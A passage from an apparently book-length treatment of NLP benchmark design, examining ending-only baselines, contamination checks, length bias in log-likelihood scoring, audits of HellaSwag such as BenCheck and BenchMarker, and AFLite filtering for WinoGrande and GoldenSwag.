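Zellers and colleagues conclude that a model hardly needed general common sense to solve SWAG. The WikiHow result fits that conclusion but does not prove it, because the two sets differ in several ways. WikiHow endings are three times as long as ActivityNet captions, they give advice rather than describe filmed events, and their distractors came from a different generator. Such changes could lower the score even of a model with some common sense.

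The 69% on film captions is in some ways more informative, because the model had never seen a distractor written by SWAG's LSTM and so could not have learned patterns specific to that generator. It must have learned something more general from HellaSwag, even if only to recognise clumsy English.

### Scoring a language model without the context

The second version uses log-likelihood scoring. For an ending $e$ with $n$ tokens and a context $c$, the evaluator computes the average score with and without the context:

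$$s(e \mid c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(e^j \mid c, e^{<j}), \qquad s(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(e^j \mid e^{<j})$$

The ending-only score is the accuracy from always choosing the ending with the highest $s(e)$. It is above chance if gold endings tend to be more probable as text than distractors.

Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, ran this test on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and five smaller models trained on the same text. These are their results on HellaSwag.

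| Parameters | Ending only | With context | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 25.8% | 28.0% | 2.2 |
| 117 million | 29.2% | 33.5% | 4.3 |
| 417 million | 35.6% | 44.1% | 8.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 43.2% | 56.7% | 13.5 |
| 7.1 billion | 50.4% | 69.5% | 19.1 |
| 280 billion | 57.0% | 79.1% | 22.1 |

The ordinary score rose by 51 points from the smallest model to the largest, and the ending-only score rose by 31. Much of the apparent progress in common sense could therefore be progress in telling well-written endings from badly written ones. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend judging models by the difference between the two scores. This difference also grows with model size, so larger models do benefit more from the context.

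The share of the score that depends on the context varies a lot between benchmarks. On WinoGrande, where a model decides which of two things a pronoun refers to, Gopher scored 71.1% with the context and 50.8% without it, almost exactly chance. On Social IQa, which has three-way questions about people's motives and feelings, it scored 50.2% with the context and 36.3% without, where chance is 33.3%. PIQA offers two ways of doing a practical task, such as making a Halloween lantern. Gopher scored 80.5% with the task and 73.2% without, so including the task added only about seven points.

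Evaluators who remove the context have to decide what the model sees instead. Language models do not learn to judge excerpts with no preceding text, and Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) found in *Surface Form Competition* that the models' estimates of an answer's probability on its own "vary wildly". The researchers therefore put a short neutral phrase before the answer, such as "because" for questions about causes.

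GPT-3 scored 43.5% on HellaSwag without the context. With the context, it scored 57.6% by total log-probability and 77.2% by average log-probability per token. The 43.5% figure also uses total log-probability, so the context added about 14 points. Comparing 43.5% with 77.2% would also attribute to the context about 20 points that come from correcting for length.

Holtzman and colleagues also tried subtracting each ending's own log-probability from its score, as Krishna and colleagues did later. This lowered GPT-3's score on HellaSwag from 57.6% to 53.5%, but raised it on Story Cloze from 79.3% to 84.0%. Subtraction probably helped on Story Cloze because an ending's own probability was mostly noise there. GPT-3 scored only 51.9% from the endings alone, where chance is 50%. On HellaSwag, an ending's own probability helps identify the right answer, so subtracting it removes useful information.

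This form of the test can miss cues in the endings. On Story Cloze, GPT-3 could not pick out the right ending without the context, but the classifier that Schwartz and colleagues trained on the endings did much better than chance. A benchmark builder who expects others to fine-tune models on the data should therefore also test the endings with a trained classifier.

A third option is to list the four endings under letters, so that the model can compare them directly. In experiments by Balepur and colleagues (2024), LLaMA-2 70B scored 58.5% on HellaSwag this way, without the context, after seeing ten solved examples. To test whether the comparison mattered, they also gave the model the context with one ending at a time and had it answer true or false. LLaMA-2 did worse on this test than it did with all four endings and no context. Two smaller models, Mixtral and Phi-2, did better when judging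 endings one at a time, perhaps because four long endings were too much text for them to handle at once.

### Counting the answers that stay the same

Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed ending-only study of HellaSwag in *What the HellaSwag?*, later revised and renamed *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* They tested eight models with one to two billion parameters and two with 32 billion on the validation questions, deleting the context and the activity label but keeping any opening words of the last sentence, such as "He". In one question, a man is sitting on a roof, and the endings have him wrapping a pair of skis, ripping off tiles, holding a Rubik's cube or pulling up roofing. Given only "He", the Rubik's cube ending is as likely as any other.

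Chizhov and colleagues found that, on average, models gave the same answer to HellaSwag questions with and without the context 68% of the time. The figure was similar when they replaced the context with the filler text "Lorem ipsum dolor". They conclude that the context is not decisive in those cases, and that HellaSwag cannot accurately measure common-sense reasoning.

Their results also show how often each model was right, which gives a more mixed picture. The table shows six of their twelve runs, as percentages of all questions. The two scores are sums of their figures, and each row leaves out the questions on which the model chose two different wrong endings.

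| Model and scoring method | Ending only | With context | Right both times | Same wrong ending | Right only with context | Right only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, likelihood | 32 | 42 | 26 | 39 | 16 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, likelihood | 47 | 62 | 43 | 26 | 19 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, likelihood | 62 | 84 | 60 | 12 | 24 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, replies with a number | 70 | 92 | 67 | 3 | 25 | 3 |
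| OLMo 2 32B, likelihood | 65 | 87 | 64 | 9 | 23 | 1 |
| OLMo 2 32B, replies with a number | 50 | 86 | 45 | 5 | 41 | 5 |

DeepSeek's small model kept its answer on 65% of the questions, but on 39% it picked the same wrong ending twice. It may have ignored the context, or read it and not been good enough to benefit.

Even a perfect model would give many of the same answers when the context is removed. If a model answers every question correctly with the context and 65% correctly without it, 65% of its answers stay the same, although it may have used the context every time. The share of unchanged answers is high whenever the ending-only score is high, so it is weak evidence of how a model uses the context when it has one.

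Gains and losses are more useful than the difference between the two accuracies. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of how models judge the mistakes of AI agents, notes that this difference equals gains minus losses, and reports both gains and losses. When scored by likelihood, OLMo 2 answered 23% of the questions correctly only with the context, and 1% only without it. It missed about 35% without the context, so the context corrected about two thirds of its errors. Llama 3.2 missed 53%, and the context corrected just over a third of those. The bigger model makes better use of the context, as Hoffmann and colleagues also found.

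A model's score without the context depends on the scoring method as well as the model and the benchmark. With the context, OLMo 2 scored about the same whether it replied with an ending's number or Chizhov and colleagues compared the endings' likelihoods. Without the context, it scored 50% with numbers and 65% by likelihood. Qwen 2.5 scored higher with numbers both with and without the context.

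The models also tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Without the context, all ten were right on the same 18% of questions. If their successes had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one question in 2,000. All ten were wrong on another 25%, whereas ten random guessers would all miss only about 6%. On those questions, something in the endings seems to consistently make models choose a distractor. Answering them correctly with the context is better evidence of understanding than answering the 18% correctly, because the model has to overcome a misleading cue.

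Removing the context lowered the models' scores more on ActivityNet than on WikiHow. Chizhov and colleagues suggest that WikiHow's longer endings reveal more of the situation. Models may also identify the gold ending from grammar and length, or because the WikiHow article was in their training data.

### What an ending-only score does not prove

An ending-only score above chance shows that the endings contain a clue, but not that a model uses the clue when it also has the context. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI, the dataset in which Gururangan and colleagues found many giveaway words. RoBERTa got 70% of the answers right from the hypotheses alone and 91% when it also had the premises.

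They then took 300 SNLI questions that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had answered correctly, and rewrote the premises so that a different answer became right. In one question, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise has her walking an ox through a green field, which makes the hypothesis false. The new premise has her sitting on an ox in the Sahara, which makes it true. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer.

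RoBERTa got at least 76% right for five of the six kinds of change. It scored 42% on the other, which turned a hypothesis that might be true into one that is definitely true. So it mostly used the premise, even though its training data was full of clues.

Next-segment benchmarks could also be tested by changing the context so that a wrong ending becomes the right one. One wrong ending to SWAG's piano question is "is in the crowd, watching the dancers". If the context is changed to a woman arriving late at a ballet and finding her seat, that ending becomes correct. A model that still prefers the ending about piano keys is not using the context.

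Trichelair and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older test in which a model decides whom a pronoun refers to. Swapping two names in a sentence, such as Emma and Janie, should swap the answer. With its better scoring method, the larger of the two GPT-2 models they tested scored 67.9% before the swap and 61.8% after it, but it changed its answer for only 63% of the sentences.

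Because rewriting contexts by hand is slow, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* by replacing each premise with a random one from another question. Two unrelated sentences almost always call for the answer "might be true", so a model that keeps answering "definitely true" or "definitely false" is ignoring the premise. They tested 15 models on ten datasets and found that models did not always rely on the clues in the data, and that this depended mostly on the dataset. GPT-3 became less sensitive to the swapped part as it received more solved examples, even though its accuracy went up.

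They prefer swapping the context to deleting it because a model that learned from complete questions may behave oddly when half of the question is missing, and the researcher cannot tell this apart from the model ignoring the context. A next-segment question has no "neutral" answer, so the researcher would have to check how often the model still picks the original gold ending after the swap. If it does so as often as with the real context, it is choosing by the endings.

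### Good endings can also score above chance

A model could score a little above 25% from the endings alone even if the distractors were carefully written. Gold endings describe things that really happened, which are on average more common than things someone made up to be wrong. A distractor has to be unlikely in its own context, and an event that is unlikely in one situation is often unlikely in others. Adversarial matching avoids this problem, and BERT scored close to chance on VCR when given only the answers.

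This can hardly explain T5's 72% on HellaSwag or OLMo 2's 65%. A model that always ruled out one distractor and guessed among the rest would score 33%, and one that always ruled out two would score 50%. So in a typical HellaSwag question, these models can reject more than two of the three distractors without knowing the situation. If they reject them as absurd rather than badly written, they are using some knowledge of the world. But HellaSwag's builders wanted to measure whether a model knows what follows from a given situation, which such questions do not require.

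A model may also infer the missing context from the endings. SWAG and HellaSwag generate their distractors from the context, so the distractors are usually on the same topic. The endings in SWAG's darts question mention darts, an arrow, a target and a disk, so a reader could guess the scene from them.

In 2024, Balepur and colleagues had four models guess the missing question and then answer it. Three of the four did better on HellaSwag this way than when they chose an ending directly. The researchers read LLaMA-2's guesses only for ARC, because HellaSwag's contexts were too long to compare easily. Of the 43 guessed questions that made sense and led to the right answer, 42% had the same meaning as the real question.

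Newer models are better at this. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on ARC, MMLU and a set of graduate-level questions, with and without written reasoning before the answer. All 12 models beat chance without seeing the questions, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 cases with the questions and in only 15 of 36 without them.

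The researchers also read 180 of the explanations that three models gave on ARC. Some relied on shallow tricks, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or guessed the question. The guessed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% of the time when it answered wrongly. Shallow tricks were more common in wrong answers.

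A model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, though these explanations passed several consistency checks. Exam questions also differ from story endings. An exam question with three non-renewable resources among its options is probably asking for the renewable one, while an ending in which a man holds up a razor could follow many scenes. So these results show that an ending-only score can come from reasoning, but not that HellaSwag's does. T5's result suggests that it doesn't, because T5 learned from the endings themselves and found nothing on ARC, where knowledge and reasoning would have helped.

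### A low score does not prove that a benchmark is clean

An ending-only test can detect only clues that are in the endings. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by adding one code word to each premise in SNLI and another to each hypothesis, so that the pair identified the answer but neither word did so alone. A model that saw both sentences could use the code to score 100% without understanding either, while a model that saw only one learned nothing from it.

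Real benchmarks contain weaker versions of this. In ChapterBreak, for example, the gold endings share words with their contexts. A builder who takes distractors from real text needs a test for word overlap as well as an ending-only test.

### Whether the models had seen the questions before

A model may also find the gold ending without the context because its training data included the question or the article the question came from. Researchers call this contamination. HellaSwag's validation questions and answers have been public since 2019, and the WikiHow articles were on the web before that.

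In 2024, Balepur and colleagues tested for contamination with prompts that a model could answer only from memory. They gave the context but made all four endings identical, left them blank, or removed them, and asked the model for the letter of the right ending. With one slight exception, none of the four models did better than always choosing the most common letter, so they had probably not memorised the answer letters.

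This test detects only one kind of memorisation. The researchers acknowledge that it would miss a model trained on the questions with the endings in a different order. It would also miss a model trained on the WikiHow article but not on HellaSwag. Such a model has not memorised that the answer is B, but it may assign the real ending a higher probability than the others because that text was in its training data. This kind of contamination matters most under log-likelihood scoring, and it would raise the score with or without the context.

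Chizhov and colleagues give two arguments against contamination as the main cause. The first is that many of the unchanged answers were wrong, and a model that had memorised the correct answers would not repeat its mistakes. This shows that memorisation cannot explain all the unchanged answers, but it could still explain those that were right both times, which are the ones that raise the ending-only score.

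The second argument against copying from near-duplicates uses HellaSwag's public training questions, which models may have seen. For each validation question, the researchers measured the distance to similar questions in the training split. If models were copying, the questions on which a model kept its answer without the context should have been closer to the training split than those on which it changed its answer. The distances did not differ significantly, either for models with published training data or for models whose data are secret.

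But the comparison would not reveal whether a model had seen the validation questions or the original articles, because it could have seen either even if the training split contained no close match.

Gopher gives a better idea of how much of the ending-only score remains without contamination. Its developers removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the test sets, and it still scored 57.0% on HellaSwag's endings alone. Some WikiHow passages may have slipped through, such as those in articles that share only a few sentences with a question. T5 provides separate evidence, because it learned to spot the gold endings from training questions and could then spot them in new ones. A benchmark builder could test the effect of contamination directly by making new questions in the same way from articles published after a model's training ended, then comparing the model's ending-only scores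 on the old and new sets.

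## Finding the cues and errors left in finished items

A model that scores 65% on HellaSwag when shown only the endings must be using cues in them, but you can't tell which cues from the score. Finding them requires reading the questions, labelling the faults in each ending, and checking whether those faults are more common in distractors than in gold endings. Without this comparison, error rates reveal little about shortcuts. A typo that is equally common in right and wrong endings doesn't help a model choose between them, but a slight pattern in the generated endings can reveal thousands of answers even if no single ending looks faulty.

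The ending-only test can also help in choosing which questions to read first. Chizhov and colleagues tested ten models without the context, and comparing the questions all ten got right with those all ten got wrong should reveal a cue sooner than reading questions at random.

### Surge AI's reading of 300 questions

Surge AI, which sells human data labelling, had its workers read 300 random questions from HellaSwag's validation set. They marked a question as faulty if another ending seemed at least as good as the one labelled correct, or if a reader could reject a distractor without reading the context. They marked 107 questions, or 36%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

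Two questions each have one distractor that is about as good as the gold ending and another that a reader can reject on sight. In the first, men are playing lacrosse on a large green field, and the gold ending, which has a typo, says they run "side to side of the ield". One distractor has them run around in a field playing lacrosse, which fits at least as well and is better English. Another has them "watching int lacrosse playing". The second is a WikiHow question about getting good grades in economics, and its gold ending recommends newspapers and economics blogs. One distractor recommends a textbook, which is about as sensible, and another recommends any new textbook "by shakespeare".

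A distractor that is too good lowers a capable model's score, while an absurd one raises the score of a model that ignores the context. Surge AI published only a combined figure for these two faults, so its audit doesn't show whether HellaSwag scores are too high or too low. The company also profits when researchers distrust their data, though anyone can check its examples.

The 36% is too low to explain how well models do without the context. Even if all 107 questions had three distractors that a reader could reject on sight, someone who rejected them and guessed on the other questions would score 52%. OLMo 2 scored 65% on the endings alone, and T5-Large scored 72% after training. The models must be using some cues that Surge AI's workers didn't notice or didn't count as faults.

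### Comparing right and wrong endings fairly

Chizhov and colleagues had language models label all 10,042 validation questions. In the revised version of their study, Gemini 2.5 Flash found implausible distractors in 85.1% of the questions, grammar errors in the distractors of 68.6% of the questions, and grammar errors in 24.1% of the gold endings.

The grammar figures seem to show that wrong endings are nearly three times as likely to be faulty as right ones. But each question has three distractors and only one gold ending, so the distractors have three chances to contain a fault. If each distractor is faulty with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

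$$1 - (1 - p)^3 = 0.686, \qquad p = 1 - 0.314^{1/3} \approx 0.32$$

The fair comparison is therefore about 32% against 24%. The true figure for distractors is probably somewhat higher, because GPT probably wrote worse English for some contexts than for others. If faults cluster in this way, the same 68.6% of questions contain more faulty endings than 32% implies. An auditor can avoid the estimate by labelling each ending separately.

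The first version of the study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and produced very different counts. The table compares the two versions. Its last two columns are estimates that assume the faults are independent, and the final column gives the estimated score of a reader who rejects every ending with the fault and guesses among the rest.

| Fault | Annotator | Gold endings | Questions with a faulty distractor | Each distractor | Score from this cue |
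|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.1% | 68.6% | 32% | 28% |
| Grammar | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.1% | 39.4% | 15% | 28% |
| Makes no sense | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.5% | 84.5% | 46% | 44% |

Gemini found four times as many faulty gold endings as Claude and twice as many faulty distractors. By either count, though, obvious grammar faults would raise a guesser's score only from 25% to 28%. Language models may gain more from grammar cues, because they respond to small differences in fluency as well as outright errors.

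Implausibility looks like a much stronger cue, but the label is hard to interpret. Claude saw the context together with the four endings, and marked questions in which at least one distractor "does not make sense or is not coherent". That covers distractors that make no sense anywhere, such as the one about Shakespeare's new textbook, as well as those that make no sense only after their context, as a distractor should. Chizhov and colleagues draw this distinction in a list of requirements for future benchmarks, but their label doesn't capture it. Surge AI's workers judged whether an ending failed without the context, and they marked far fewer questions, so the 44% is probably too high. An auditor could settle this by showing annotators single endings with no context and asking which ones make sense.

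For 4.1% of the questions, Claude judged every ending implausible, including the gold one. Qwen 2.5 32B still chose the gold ending on 83% of these questions when it replied with a number and on 70% when scored by likelihood. The gold ending may have been the least bad of the four, or the model may have recognised it by its style.

Claude's labels also differ between HellaSwag's two sources. Claude found grammar faults in 11.7% of gold endings and about 17% of distractors in the ActivityNet questions, compared with 3.4% and about 15% in the WikiHow questions. Bad grammar is therefore a better clue on WikiHow, where the human text is cleaner. Claude also judged that about 55% of WikiHow distractors made no sense, compared with 34% of ActivityNet distractors. This may partly explain why models lose less accuracy on WikiHow than on ActivityNet when they can't see the context.

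### Where the bad grammar came from

Claude found grammar errors in the contexts of 95.7% of the ActivityNet questions and 12.9% of the WikiHow ones. Chizhov and colleagues mistakenly explain the first figure by writing that GPT generated these questions. As their introduction describes, the ActivityNet contexts are captions that people wrote for videos, and GPT wrote only the wrong endings.

Careless captions probably don't explain the whole 95.7% either. The gold endings come from the same captions, and Claude found faults in only 11.7% of them. At that rate, three sentences would contain at least one fault about 31% of the time. Many of the other marks may come from HellaSwag cutting the last caption off after its opening words. Claude's instructions allowed for an unfinished last sentence, but Claude may have marked some of them anyway.

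The mistake matters for repairing the benchmark, because a better generator would not improve contexts that no generator wrote. Bad grammar in the context also can't point to one ending directly, since all four endings follow the same context. The captions' errors make the gold endings look more like GPT's, which hides the answer a little. Correcting the gold endings but not the distractors would therefore make the grammar cue stronger.

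### How many questions have a second right ending

Claude flagged 21.1% of the questions as having a second right ending, and Gemini flagged 8.0%. *BenchMarker*, the toolkit in which Balepur and colleagues tested model judges, flagged 18% of a sample of up to 1,000 HellaSwag questions as having more than one correct answer.

For this rule, *BenchMarker* used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, as did Chizhov and colleagues, yet the model gave 8% in one audit and 18% in the other. Sampling error in a sample of 1,000 is only about two and a half points, so most of the gap must come from the instructions and how the auditors presented the questions.

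The prompt given to Claude shows how this can happen. It identified the gold ending, asked whether any others were equally plausible, and included two solved examples. In the first, a video shows an athlete doing a triple jump, and the gold ending has the athlete land and smack the ground. The solution lists "The video ends with closing captions" as equally good. By that standard, many ActivityNet questions have a second right ending, because most videos could end with captions. Claude found a second right ending in 31.3% of ActivityNet questions and 16.3% of WikiHow questions.

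Telling the annotator the answer may also make it more likely to agree. Claude accepted the gold ending as the best one in 96.3% of cases. Having the annotator choose before seeing the answer would be a more independent check, although a strong model might choose using the same cues the audit is meant to find.

The human scores are a rough test of these figures. If a second ending is as good as the gold one, people would choose between the two at random. They could then score at most about 89% if 21% of questions had such an ending, or 96% if 8% did. Five-person votes matched the gold ending about 95.6% of the time, which fits Gemini's figure of 8% much better. The test isn't conclusive, because people may choose the better-written of two sensible endings, which will often be the gold one. It also doesn't show that Gemini marked the right questions. Chizhov and colleagues report weak human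 agreement on both second right endings and implausible distractors.

They also rescored the models, counting as correct every ending that Claude considered equally good, and every model's score went up. The increase is weak evidence that Claude's labels were accurate, because accepting more answers can only raise a score or leave it unchanged. A fairer test would be to mark the same number of distractors as correct at random and check whether Claude's choices raised the scores by more.

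### Length and the scoring rule

Chizhov and colleagues found that longer endings tend to have a higher average log-probability per token, especially on ActivityNet. They suggest that GPT's distractors may be shorter than the gold endings, which would be an artefact in the data. They also suggest that the first words of any text are harder to predict than later ones, which would raise the average of every long ending, right or wrong.

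Chizhov and colleagues used BenCheck, the audit package they released in 2026, to show that the gold ending is the longest of the four in only 23% of questions, so always choosing the longest ending would score slightly below chance. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models they tested, scored 62% overall, with 72% when the gold ending was the longest and 59% when it wasn't. The model may prefer long endings, which would help on about a quarter of the questions and probably hurt on some of the others. The gap could also arise because a long gold ending gives the model more evidence that it fits.

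A made-up example shows how the scoring rule can create such a preference. Suppose that starting any ending lowers its log-probability by 5, and that each token lowers it by another 1.5. An ending of $n$ tokens then has a total log-probability of $-(5 + 1.5n)$, which is $-12.5$ for 5 tokens and $-27.5$ for 15.

| Scoring rule | 5 tokens | 15 tokens | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −12.5 | −27.5 | short ending |
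| Average per token | −2.5 | −1.83 | long ending |
| Total, with 1.5 added back per token | −5 | −5 | tie |

Both endings are equally natural under the model, but the total favours the short one and the average favours the long one. Dividing by length over-corrects because it treats the whole penalty as proportional to length, although the penalty for starting is the same for every ending. This error can outweigh real evidence. Suppose the short ending is the gold one and the context makes it easier to predict, reducing its starting penalty to 3. Its average rises to −2.1, but the long ending still has the higher average.

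Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that this kind of over-correction is common. He proposes "Bayesian accuracy", which makes an explicit assumption about how likely answers of each length are and uses it to compute the probability that each candidate is the answer. This removes effects proportional to length, like the 1.5 per token in the example. The method needs no extra model runs, and it showed less length bias than either the total or the average across the benchmarks tested.

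Measuring length in different units doesn't solve the problem. In *multiple choice normalization*, the research group EleutherAI explains why its widely used evaluation program reports accuracy by total log-probability and by log-probability per byte, but not by average log-probability per token. Two models that assign the same probability to every text would get different per-token scores if they split words into tokens differently. Per-byte scores are easier to compare between models, but Chizhov and colleagues found that they also vary with the length of the ending.

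Corrections for length bias can also just move the mistakes to other questions. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested two corrections on models that answer questions about images. One divided the answer's log-probability by a power of its length, and the other subtracted the answer's log-probability without the image. Both raised accuracy on questions where the right answer was shorter and lowered it where the right answer was longer, so average accuracy rose only slightly or fell.

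An auditor can check whether a length effect comes from the scoring rule or the endings by comparing a model's accuracy when the gold ending is the longest with its accuracy when it is the shortest, scoring by both total and average log-probability. If the model does better on long gold endings under one rule and on short ones under the other, the scoring rule is probably responsible. If it does better on long ones under both, the endings probably contain a cue. Builders can't control which rule later evaluators will use, so it is safer to keep the four endings close in length. In half of HellaSwag's validation questions, though, the shortest ending is more than 17% shorter than the longest.

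### What BenCheck and *BenchMarker* can detect

Benchmark builders can run similar audits on other benchmarks with BenCheck, which came out of the work on HellaSwag, or *BenchMarker*, which draws on rules that teachers use for exams.

*BenchMarker* checks each question for contamination, shortcuts and writing errors. To detect contamination, it searches Google for the question and its answer, then uses GPT-5 to judge whether any of the pages contain the question. According to human labels, 86% of the questions it flagged were online, but it missed many others, partly because Google's search API returns fewer pages than its website.

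The check flagged almost no HellaSwag questions, but this is weak reassurance because the check ignores pages that contain the underlying information without the question itself. It would probably not flag a WikiHow article that contains the context and the gold ending word for word, although a model could have learned the ending from it.

*BenchMarker* checks whether models find the correct answer through shortcuts or by reasoning. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each see only the answer options, choose one and guess the question, and a judge model compares each guess with the real question. *BenchMarker* reports a shortcut if at least two of the three models chose correctly but guessed the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, the models often chose correctly from the options alone, but they had usually guessed the question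 too. Taking these guesses into account reduced the share of shortcuts from 83% to 6%.

*BenchMarker* found shortcuts in 31% of the HellaSwag questions, but part of that is luck. If three models guessed at random, at least two would be right on about 16% of four-way questions. The check also works poorly for story endings, because a model may have good reasons for its choice and still guess a different context from the real one. With the contexts restored, ten models averaged 74% on the flagged questions and 79% on the rest, so the features *BenchMarker* flagged did not make the questions easier overall.

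The third check uses 19 rules from a guide to writing exam questions, with a separate judge for each rule. Every HellaSwag question broke at least two of the rules, and the average question broke more than 40% of them. But even a perfect next-segment question would often break two of the rules. One forbids asking people to complete an unfinished sentence, which is how many HellaSwag questions work, and the other requires the question to state the whole problem without relying on the options.

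Some of the other rules are useful for next-segment benchmarks. *BenchMarker* found options of unequal length or detail in 52% of HellaSwag questions, and options that did not match each other or the question grammatically in 68%. The overall share of faulty questions is much less informative. Surge AI found faults in 36% of HellaSwag questions, Claude in about 95%, and *BenchMarker* in all of them. These figures differ mainly because each audit counted different things.

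*BenchMarker* also checks each question separately, so it can miss patterns that are visible only across the whole set, such as the negations in SNLI's false hypotheses. BenCheck counts how often the gold ending is the longest across the whole set, but this covers only length. To find other patterns, the auditor has to compare how often each word or phrase appears in gold endings and in distractors, or train a classifier on the endings and look at what it relies on.

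Balepur and colleagues advise against using their tool as the only check. It flags questions but doesn't repair them, so a builder can pass the flagged ones to a human reviewer or discard them.

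## Removing flawed or easy items from a finished benchmark

Deleting a question takes less work than repairing it, and a benchmark with thousands of questions can lose many and still be useful for comparing models. The simplest reason to delete a question is that it contains a clear error. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reviewed 3,662 questions from 15 benchmarks and removed 662 bad ones, or 18%. Two benchmarks lost none of their 200 questions, while another lost 352 of 600. The paper reports error counts instead of accuracy because the researchers expected models to score in the high 90s on many of these sets.

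Other builders delete questions that a model answers too easily. This is riskier, because a model can answer a question easily either by understanding the situation or by using a cue in the endings.

### How AFLite chooses what to delete

The best-known method for deleting easy questions is AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), which has six steps. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for the benchmark of the same name, in which a model decides which of two people or things a sentence refers to.

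1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the data, then discard that part.
2. Use the tuned model to turn every remaining question into a vector. These vectors never change.
3. Split the questions at random, train a linear classifier on one portion, and have it predict the answers in the other. A linear classifier just multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results.
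4. Repeat step 3 with many random splits, and compute a predictability score for each question.
5. Delete the questions with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, if their scores reach a threshold.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on the remaining questions. Stop when a round deletes fewer questions than the fixed number, or when the set reaches its minimum size.

The predictability score of question $i$ is the share of predictions that were right, counting only the splits that left the question out of training:

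$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{|\{\hat{y} \in E(i) : \hat{y} = y_i\}|}{|E(i)|}$$

Here $E(i)$ is the collection of predictions for the question and $y_i$ is its correct answer.

For WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues trained 64 classifiers per round, each on 10,000 questions, and set the threshold at 0.75. They started with about 47,000 questions, so in the first round each question was left out of training for about 50 classifiers. AFLite could delete the question if at least 38 of those 50 answered it correctly. It deleted at most 500 questions per round, so the whole process took about 70 rounds and 4,500 classifiers.

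AFLite deletes questions instead of swapping their endings, so it needs no generator or spare endings and works on questions written entirely by people. It also takes much less compute, because it doesn't retrain a large model in every round. But it can't repair flawed questions, so if nearly every question has the same kind of cue, as happened with SWAG's LSTM endings, AFLite has to delete most of the set or leave the cue in.

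### WinoGrande before and after

Crowd workers wrote 77,000 WinoGrande questions in nearly identical pairs called twins, in which a changed word reverses the answer. In one pair, Robert wakes up at nine and Samuel at six, and the solver must decide who has less time to get ready for school or, in the twin, who has more. Three other workers checked each question, and 53,000 passed. The builders used 6,000 of these to fine-tune RoBERTa, and AFLite reduced the other 47,000 to 12,282.

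Sakaguchi and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the vectors of questions whose answer was the first option with those of questions whose answer was the second. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was 2.53 before filtering with AFLite and 0.12 after it. Deleting questions at random left it at 2.51, and deleting twins with telltale words left it at 2.42. The vectors came from the same RoBERTa model that AFLite had used, so this check confirms that the filter worked as intended but can't detect cues that RoBERTa missed.

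In one deleted pair of sentences, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. The positive word refers to the toy he loves, and Sakaguchi and colleagues count this match in sentiment as an artefact. This is debatable, since a person would also reason that animals play with what excites them.

On the filtered test set, RoBERTa scored 79.1%, BERT 64.9% and the majority vote of three crowd workers 94.0%, where chance is 50%. RoBERTa's score depended on the deleted questions, most of which the builders had put back as extra training data, making 40,938 training questions in all. When RoBERTa trained only on the 9,248 training questions that AFLite had kept, it did no better than chance. The smaller training set doesn't explain this, because RoBERTa scored 74.7% after training on a random 10,234 questions from the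 larger set. RoBERTa evidently learned something from the deleted questions that also helped with the ones AFLite kept. This may have been real understanding, or the two groups may still have shared cues that the linear classifiers couldn't detect.

AFLite also broke up many of the pairs, and about a third of the remaining questions have no twin. The words that twins share can't reveal the answer, because they appear with both answers, but a question that has lost its twin no longer has this protection.

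### GoldenSwag: 1,525 of 10,042 questions

Chizhov and colleagues deleted faulty and easy questions from HellaSwag's validation set and released the result, GoldenSwag, with the first version of their study in April 2025. Most of the filters used labels that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given the questions. The table lists the filters in order.

| Filter | Deleted | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic content | 6 | 10,036 |
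| Context ungrammatical or nonsensical | 4,064 | 5,972 |
| Gold ending ungrammatical or nonsensical | 191 | 5,781 |
| Ungrammatical distractor | 1,975 | 3,806 |
| Gold ending not the best one | 89 | 3,717 |
| All four endings nonsensical | 23 | 3,694 |
| More than one right ending | 583 | 3,111 |
| Endings differ in length by more than 30% | 96 | 3,015 |
| Endings differ by 15% to 30%, and the gold ending is longest | 414 | 2,601 |
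| At least seven of ten models right without the context | 1,076 | 1,525 |

The number of questions each filter removes depends on the order of the filters. Claude had found a second right ending in about 2,100 questions, but earlier filters had already deleted most of them.

The filter for faulty contexts did the most damage because Claude had marked nearly all the ActivityNet contexts as ungrammatical. At most about 140 of the 3,243 ActivityNet questions could have passed it, and 98.2% of the final GoldenSwag came from WikiHow. If many of those marks only reflect HellaSwag's cut-off video captions, GoldenSwag lost nearly all its ActivityNet questions because of their format.

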